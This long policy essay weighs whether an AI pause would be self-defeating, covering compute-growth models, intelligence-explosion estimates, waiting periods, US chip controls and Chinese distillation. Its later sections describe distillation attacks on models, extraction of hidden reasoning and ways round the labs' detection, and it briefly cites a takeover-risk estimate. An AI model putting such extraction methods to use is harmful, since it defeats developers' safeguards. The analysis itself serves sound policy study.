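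Abiri's strongest reply for supporters of a pause concerns the third premise. Some people want democracies to reach AGI first so that it embodies democratic values. Abiri answers that authoritarian states need not develop a system if they can steal it or modify a leaked copy, as outsiders did with Meta's LLaMA model after it leaked in 2023. If he is right, racing does not keep a dangerous system away from hostile governments and may give it to them sooner. Developers could improve their security, but that takes time, and a race leaves little of it.

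### Which pause people are arguing about

The writer Scott Alexander suspects that many opponents of an AI pause are arguing against a unilateral pause, which hardly anyone has proposed. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China that both sides could monitor and enforce. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead if America paused alone. The supporter quotes PauseAI, the biggest activist group in this area, as "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, also rejects the idea of one country stopping and falling behind.

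Alexander's supporter lists objections that deserve an answer: China might refuse or cheat, people would have to wait for the benefits of AI, and a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. The supporter suggests that both governments agree in advance on what would trigger a pause and what evidence of control would end it. People could keep using existing models during the pause. The supporter also argues that China has more reason than America to accept a pause because it is losing the race, though China might still break its word.

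Alexander invented both speakers, so the dialogue is not evidence of how often people make this mistake. It does show that the self-defeat claim, in its usual form, does not apply to a joint pause. To extend the claim to a joint pause, an opponent has to argue that China would not sign or would cheat undetected, which are questions about diplomacy and inspection.

### Slowing down alone or together

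Supporters of restriction disagree about whether America has to wait for China before it acts. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei wants democratic countries to slow down first, but only as far as their lead allows. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the technology writer Alberto argues that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead.

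The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers this too optimistic. Eli Lifland, responding for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement with China is likely to be necessary. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though he notes that Amodei never says so outright.

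Much of the disagreement is about how fast safety research can reduce the risk. If a 10% risk halves every two years, it falls to 5% after two years but takes more than six and a half years to reach 1%. To reach 1% in two years, researchers would have to halve the risk about every seven months. Amodei expects a great deal from an extra year or two. Lifland doubts that anyone is that close to making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, even taking into account the companies' plans to use AI for the research. He calls those plans nebulous. His group also calculates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

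Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. Until China agreed, this would in practice be a unilateral pause, so Lifland is an exception to Alexander's "almost nobody". But unlike the pause that Alexander's fictional opponent fears, this one would depend on what China did. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down too. That fallback is close to what Amodei wants to do now.

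## How far compute and money set the pace of AI development

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time a slowdown needs to gain. How much it can gain depends on what developers need to make progress. If they need ever more chips, a government can slow them by limiting chips, and a holdout with few chips will advance slowly. Limiting new chips will gain much less time if AI systems can keep improving their own methods on the chips developers already have.

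### A model that ties progress to compute

A common measure of an AI system's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the 50% time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Developers' compute also grew exponentially in those years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons.

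They start by assuming that the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Doubling the efficiency of the methods therefore raises the time horizon as much as doubling the training compute.

They also assume that better methods come from experiments, and that experimental compute *E* limits how fast methods improve. In their model,

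growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

where *k* is a constant. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. If a developer stopped adding experimental compute, *A* would still rise, but every rise would make the right-hand side smaller, so progress would keep slowing down. To improve its methods at a steady rate, the developer has to keep increasing *E*. The growth rate of *A* then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. One estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, which means that its methods improve almost as fast as its experimental compute grows.

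Now suppose that a 1% rise in effective compute raises the time horizon by γ%, and that training and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*. Then

growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to *g*, the growth rate of compute, and halving one halves the other. Halving the growth rate of compute is a milder restriction than halving compute itself, since a developer whose compute used to quadruple every year would still double it every year.

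A system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time is 3.4 doublings away from doing the same with tasks that take a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. If time horizons double every four months, a developer gets there in 13.5 months. If compute growth halves, it takes 27 months, a delay of a little over a year. At seven months per doubling, the two figures would be about 24 and 47 months. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could say with much confidence when a system had reached 167 hours.

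Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so in this model the 3.4 doublings in the same example require roughly 175 times as much effective compute. With λ/β at 0.95, better methods supply a factor of about 12, and the developer still needs about 14 times as much training compute. A holdout that copied every new method but could not get more chips would fall well short of the goal.

### Testing the model

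Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained its small and large models with nearly the same methods, so *A* stays fixed within a family and only *C* changes. If the model is right, multiplying training compute by ten should multiply the time horizon by the same factor at every scale and in both families. Whitfill's team measured Llama's time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from scores on standard tests.

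A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The trend levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which is not the most efficient way to use compute on a large model. When the researchers counted only the compute an efficient developer would have needed for the same result, R² rose to 0.949.

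This is decent evidence that more compute lengthens time horizons at a predictable rate when methods stay the same. But methods hardly changed within either family, so the test cannot show whether progress in methods depends on experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard it as decisive, since it covers only two families and the levelling off may be real. If it is, a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons by more than their main forecast suggests, because each doubling of the time horizon takes more compute than the last.

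That forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its spending, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Systems that complete one-month tasks half the time then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. Systems that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because developers reach that milestone later, after more years of slow compute growth. The forecast includes no government restrictions, so the delays of four to seven years come only from a company increasing its budget more slowly.

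The projection starts from a seven-month doubling time, so its dates are too late if time horizons now double every four months. Such an acceleration would also test the model. Going from seven months to four means growing 75% faster, which the model allows only if the growth rate of compute also rises by 75%. If compute growth has not sped up that much, something else is driving progress.

Labour might set the pace. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which methods depend on human researchers as well as on experiments. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, a small difference. But that calculation covers only human researchers, and OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year. A company could add AI systems that do research far faster than that.

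### Whether AI research can outrun compute

The model excludes what Whitfill and colleagues call a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find better methods, those methods produce more capable AI systems, and the cycle speeds up without additional chips. The researchers say their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

AI systems already do a lot of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, collect the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). According to Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that they complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These are the company's own figures, and progress need not speed up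 in proportion, because the work still left to people may limit it. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues judge that the evidence supports rapid progress towards automated AI research but is less clear on how much this would speed up AI capabilities.

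If AI systems did all the research, each improvement in methods would in effect enlarge the AI workforce, but it would also use up one of the easier ideas. Economists compare these two effects with a number called the returns to research effort, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1, because ideas then run out faster than the workforce grows. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that at those values, with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

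Whitfill co-wrote both an estimate that points to an explosion and a model that excludes one. The two are compatible because the estimate of *r* applies if the supply of research labour sets the pace, and the compute model applies if experiments do.

Which of them applies depends largely on how big an experiment has to be. If researchers can trust a new method only after trying it at close to full scale, they need bigger experiments as frontier models grow. In that case, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that a purely software-driven explosion is impossible. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and AI systems might learn to do this better. Training also takes time, and a frontier run can last three months or more, although developers can keep improving an existing model in the meantime.

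Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong the feedback already is. They describe two loops. In the first, better methods make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, better methods produce more capable AI systems, which help find further improvements. Progress in methods sustains its own acceleration if a 1% improvement in methods, through both loops combined, raises the amount of new progress by more than 1%.

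To apply this, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that the feedback becomes self-sustaining if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. So in September 2026 the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself, but Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it is getting stronger. They also point out that progress in methods has historically depended on growing compute. Chan and colleagues agree that AI research has not reached the threshold and think newer systems are probably approaching it.

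Both calculations are rough, because companies do not publish how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Theory cannot replace the missing data. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, covers only how AI replaces human thinking in research and leaves out experimental compute, which its author accepts could be a bottleneck.

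A strong feedback loop would help opponents of restriction argue that a limit on new chips comes too late, since a developer with a good model and a large stock of chips could carry on without more. A holdout with few chips would still be at a disadvantage, because AI researchers run on chips too. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A group with a thousandth of the compute could run only a thousandth as many. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes the same point about China, which has about a ninth of America's AI compute.

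### What waiting periods and delays would gain

The AI Futures Project has modelled several restrictions that American companies might adopt or Congress might impose. Lifland gives results for waiting periods and for Anthropic's decision to postpone one training run by six weeks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a research compute cap, which would let companies use only 15% of their compute to make models more capable.

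| Restriction | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
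| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. His figures for the longer waiting period assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions he considers generous. Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough.

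Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic moved the start of one pretraining run from November to January to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. This six-week delay sets progress back by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting with the help of existing models and will have better methods to use in the run by January. The delay also happens only once, whereas the 14-day wait recurs with every new frontier model.

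Amodei, by contrast, calls the six weeks a lot because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report. He expects smaller-scale work to recover some of the lost ground, but far from all of it. He could be right that Anthropic will fall behind its competitors even if Lifland is right that dangerous AI will arrive at almost the same time as it would have otherwise. Lifland does think his group's model slightly underestimates this delay.

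An equation from Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, helps to explain the other differences. Leaving out a constant, it is

speed of progress = *φ* × √(research compute)

where *φ* is how much the best available AI model speeds up research. A waiting period lowers *φ*, because researchers have to work with an older model. This costs little while each model is only slightly more useful than the one before. It costs much more once AI does most of the research and improves quickly, which is why the wait has a larger effect on the automation of white-collar work than on the earlier automation of AI research. In Gan's scenario, researchers would have to use models 21 months old before any stage of progress came a full year late. Even the nine-month lag that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested in August is less than half of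 that.

A research compute cap lowers the other term in the equation from the first day. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) see this as the main advantage of caps, but they expect waiting periods to help more in the long run. Politics aside, they would use both.

Some arithmetic helps explain the one-year estimate for the cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable, so a 15% cap cuts that research compute by more than three-quarters. But if the company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, its permitted research compute returns to the old amount after a little over a year. A cap set as a percentage therefore allows more research every month unless the regulator keeps lowering it. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they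 want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

New chips can also shorten the delay caused by a complete halt. Gan's scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work, which takes 18 months at full speed. Suppose a developer stops all capability research for the first year, then resumes it with the usual half of its compute. By then it has four times as many chips, so research runs twice as fast and, according to the equation, finishes about five months late. For the delay to last the full year, the developer would have to resume with an eighth of its compute, which is as much as it would have used a year earlier. A government that ends a pause without any further limit on chips or research may therefore lose more than half of the time it gained.

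These calculations agree partly because they share assumptions. Gan takes the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project, which reached it by judgment rather than measurement. Gan chose the square root as an illustration.

If research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, a leader that gives up three-quarters of its research compute would still work at half speed. ChinaTalk similarly argues that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect. But the same relationship would help a holdout that is short of chips. With a ninth of the leader's compute and equally good models and methods, it would work at a third of the leader's speed.

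### Who can pay for frontier AI

Chips and data centres cost so much that money also limits the pace. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI predicted that compute growth would soon slow for financial reasons. Investors could in theory pay for several orders of magnitude more computing, but this would take hundreds of billions of dollars with no certainty of a return. Epoch AI expected them to go step by step instead, building something, selling it, and then deciding whether to build more. Larger projects also take longer from the first decision to the finished product, so each step takes more time than the last.

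Since then, investors have continued to provide very large sums. Profile.ru reports that Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Chan and colleagues write that frontier AI companies are spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Few organisations other than governments have ever spent on that scale. The AI Futures Project's worked example counts three frontier companies.

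The cost of frontier AI development is a strong reason to doubt that criminals or a hidden laboratory could keep up with the leading developers on their own. Raising $100 billion requires investors, customers and published accounts, and a group that has to stay hidden can have none of these. It could still steal a finished model or wait for costs to fall.

A rival company abroad is in a different position, since a restriction in America might send it customers and investors. Anthropic warned of a similar risk in the prospectus for its share sale, where it wrote that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the six-week delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, but there is no sign that investors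 punished the company for it. They might react very differently to a law that stopped it from developing better models for years.

Some restrictions could even fund later growth. Larsen and Dean's cap would move chips from research to paying customers, so a company under the cap might earn more in the short term, buy more chips, and have a larger stock of them when the cap ended. Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of loop in their account of AI progress, in which higher output pays for more computing and data.

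Electricity, as well as money, could limit compute growth, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Fist and colleagues worry that a political backlash against AI could lead to broad bans on new data centres. In the compute model, any of these limits would delay a given capability, just as a deliberate restriction would. The effect on holdouts depends on where the shortage is. If American companies cannot get enough power, their lead shrinks, whereas a worldwide chip shortage would most hurt developers who already have too few chips.

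A state can also pay for AI without expecting a profit. Investors who lose confidence can stop a company, but they have much less influence over a government that believes its security is at stake. China is therefore limited more by its supply of chips than by money.

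## What chip controls and copying show about China

The United States has restricted China's supply of chips for years without China's consent, and this is the closest thing to a real test of the claim that restrictions are futile. If the claim is right, the controls should have made almost no difference.

### What the controls cover and what gets past them

The controls apply to AI chips, the machines that make them and the very fast memory the chips need. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the American and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and the United States has banned sales of the memory to China since December 2024. China struggles to replace either. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year, and the United States makes about 50 times as much AI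 computing power as China.

The rules on finished chips have always had gaps. In March 2025, Somala complained in *Ban the H20* that they targeted chips for training and left Chinese companies free to buy the H20, an Nvidia chip suited to inference. In January 2026, the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for games and design, which fall just under the legal limits.

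Smuggling also gets chips into China. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth, though a single case is a poor guide to the total. Enforcement can help. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, though some of that trade may have moved elsewhere.

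80,000 Hours says that renting chips is the biggest way round the controls. Until recently, American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from using them in data centres abroad. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs a cluster of these chips in Norway, and most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore.

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some operators already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission,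 which the department will grant or refuse case by case.

80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. So the controls leak badly, but China has not found a substitute for what they cover. In a report, the US House Select Committee on the CCP similarly calls the controls much narrower than people think, but concludes that China could not have a competitive AI industry without imported equipment and memory, American chips in foreign data centres, and capabilities copied from American models.

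The controls explain only part of the difference in compute. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch measures the gap by comparing the dates on which models from the two countries reached similar scores on its Capabilities Index. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it was released on 1 December 2025, and OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 seven and a half months earlier.

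Such figures are imprecise. Epoch's margin of error puts DeepSeek-V3.2's score between 141.0 and 147.2. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 141.0 in January 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 slightly exceeded 147.2 in July, so DeepSeek might have been from about five to ten months behind.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months.

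These are all backward-looking gaps, in the terms of scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* They measure the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. This is closer to what premise 3 is about, but estimating it requires a forecast. The think tank IAPS expects a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by February 2027, about ten months after Anthropic announced Mythos, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

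Public release dates can understate or overstate how far China is behind the United States. ChinaTalk points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to its estimate of the American lead. In 2023, however, some Chinese companies held models back for three to six months while regulators wrote China's first rules on generative AI, so release dates from that period probably made China look further behind than it was.

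Timing also affects how close a follower looks. In July 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria said K3 had disproved the belief that America was pulling further ahead. David Sacks argued that America could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

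Artificial Analysis, a company that combines scores from many tests, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released better models, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI, China Closes the Technology* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in November K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the same index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which accounts for some of that difference. Judging the race in the week of a big Chinese release would have overstated China's position.

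### What copying is worth

A lead of seven months is small for a country with so many more chips. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, of how much distillation narrows the lead. The top American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

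80,000 Hours says this is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which matches the arithmetic. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each one is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months then takes two doublings, or four times the compute.

The factor of four is the weak point. IFP calibrated its estimate partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, finds that the benefit in those experiments varies greatly with the test. Distillation reduced the compute that the smaller models would otherwise have needed several-fold on graduate-level science questions and by multiple orders of magnitude on a set of mathematics problems.

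Ho looked for broader evidence and found little. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of the method, so he treats six as an upper limit for that case. His own weak guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several times over without closing it. Using IFP's 13 months, the plausible values lead to quite different results:

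| Distillation is worth | Time recovered | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the compute | 3.3 months | 9.8 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 times | 8.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 2.2 months |

A factor of four leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. If the compute advantage is worth 13 months and China is seven months behind, everything that helps China catch up, including stolen secrets and cheaper data, adds up to only six months. ChinaTalk suspects that these other kinds of "drafting" push the total above 6.5 months, but it also thinks the real lead is about nine months, which would leave only four to explain. The two views are hard to reconcile unless the compute advantage is worth more than 13 months. The starting ratio is also uncertain, and with Parrack's figure of nine to one for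 the two countries' compute, the same method gives a lead of about ten months.

Other researchers think distillation matters but disagree about how much. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without it, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Frontier developers now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by training on the answers of a model that has already gone through it. DeepSeek raised one small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model.

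IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* is more cautious. It warns that training on another model's outputs does not always improve a model, and that distillation at scale still takes substantial compute. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what three Chinese developers had used Claude for and judged the impact "very mixed".

Distillation is also common among American companies. LawAI notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. But distillation helps followers more, because a company at the front has no better model to copy.

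### Whether Chinese developers are just more efficient

Chinese companies may have stayed close to American ones by making better use of their chips. If so, an American slowdown would do little to slow them, because they would not be relying on American models.

There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, a similar model, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. A company that is short of chips has good reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, while one planning an enormous training run may prefer methods it trusts.

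Ho replies that efficiency closes the gap only if one side alone has it. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so American developers can adopt their best ideas, and a tenfold difference in compute stays tenfold. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which require chips. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, the laws that describe how those models improve with scale, and reasoning models.

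He is equally sceptical that companies can close the gap by copying research ideas. A small academic team needed about seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be odd if they could copy American research results.

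Ho makes a good case that efficiency will not get Chinese developers ahead of the frontier. He can say less about how much efficiency contributed to their current position, and he admits his evidence is limited.

### What happened when copying got harder

If copying matters a lot, Chinese progress should slow when American companies prevent it, which they began seriously trying to do in 2026. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to distillation by Chinese companies, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it reported nearly 200 million, including 151 million by Alibaba. China's government rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if America uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

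Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests distillers collect 90–99% less data than before, and it expects the measures to cost it perhaps 5–7% of revenue. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

In late November, The Business Times carried a Reuters report that Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on the new safeguards and said the rule on overseas data centres could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

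Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that blocking distillation first hurts the refinement of existing models, while losing overseas chips hurts the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap, now three to six months, could widen to about nine.

This fits the view that Chinese developers depend heavily on American models and chips, but the evidence is thin. It comes mostly from anonymous sources, companies miss deadlines for many reasons, and the two measures came too close together to separate their effects. American companies also have a commercial interest in accusing cheaper rivals of copying.

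The measures may not work for long. According to ChinaTalk, resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also helps less with coding agents, because users can see the files the agent edits and the tests it runs. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil and that governments may need to act as well.

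### What China would do if America slowed down

In December 2026, ChinaTalk used these estimates to work out how Chinese AI would fare if America restricted its own companies' inputs, for instance by capping their compute, or if the companies waited longer to release new models. It concludes that input limits would reduce the American lead substantially but probably not eliminate it, and that release delays would roughly preserve the real lead and might widen it.

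IFP's figures allow a rough check on the case of input limits. If each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months to a developer's lead, American developers who gave up half their research compute would eventually lose that much of theirs. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, roughly their whole lead today. Even then China would probably not catch up, because copying helps less when there are no better models to copy. If China relied on its own chips, it would still have only a quarter as much compute as the Americans, which by itself would put it 6.5 months behind. So the American lead would probably settle between zero and 6.5 months.

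This leaves little room for error, and it assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate in both countries. If America froze its research compute while China's continued to grow, each doubling of China's compute would cut the lead by another 3.25 months. America could offset some of that loss by also tightening controls on China. IFP wants stronger chip controls and more government help against distillation, to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated AI research.

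Release delays have a less obvious effect. Suppose American companies now hold a new model for two months before release, and a Chinese developer can match it seven months later with the help of copying. China is then nine months behind the best American models, including unreleased ones. Suppose also that, without any copying, China would reach the same level 13 months after the Americans did. If American companies now wait an extra six months before release, copying gets China there after 15 months, so it is quicker for China to go it alone:

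| | Today | With six more months of delay |
|---|---|---|
| American companies hold models back for | 2 months | 8 months |
| China's real gap, counting unreleased models | 9 months | 13 months |
| China's gap behind public American models | 7 months | 5 months |

China would fall further behind while appearing to catch up, so politicians who looked only at public models might conclude that the delay had been a mistake. The delay would also cost American companies money, although ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors.

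On the same numbers, China's dependence on copying would give America about four more months in the lead after a complete American halt. A follower that kept up its present pace would overtake the most advanced unreleased American model nine months after the halt. A follower that depends on copying would catch up with the last public American model after seven months and then have nothing better to copy. It would have to rely on its own research to overtake the unreleased model, which would happen about 13 months after the halt.

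An Economist article in Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. On these numbers, the comparison holds for about a year. After that, a country with its own chips and researchers can keep developing AI without a leader to follow.

Chinese developers could shorten that period by getting more compute. Analysts told Lin that Huawei's chips, for example, may partly fill the gap by 2027, though the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an older forecast, did not expect Chinese chipmaking to improve quickly enough to matter by then. Spies could also shorten the period by stealing unreleased models. A longer wait before release would not prevent such theft and might make it easier.

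Chinese companies could also choose to depend less on American models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He reportedly wanted to avoid trouble with Washington, and thought that copying Claude might let ByteDance keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Efforts to block distillation could push other companies the same way. Those companies would lose time at first, but an American slowdown would then affect them less.

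Automated research could do the most to break the link. Ho expects it to widen the gap between American and Chinese AI, since companies with more chips can run more automated researchers. But if America stopped its companies from using AI to improve AI and China did not, America would lose that advantage. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding, the skill most important for automated research.

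Even a reassuring estimate may not persuade American officials. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable. Nobody had a clear answer, and without one, any lead can seem too small to justify slowing down.

### Controls on a rival and rules that both sides accept

When Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, they are getting around a rule that a foreign government imposed, which is weak evidence about whether China would keep an agreement it had signed itself. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports the view of Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. China could sign a treaty that also limited American companies without conceding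 this point, though whether it would is a separate question.

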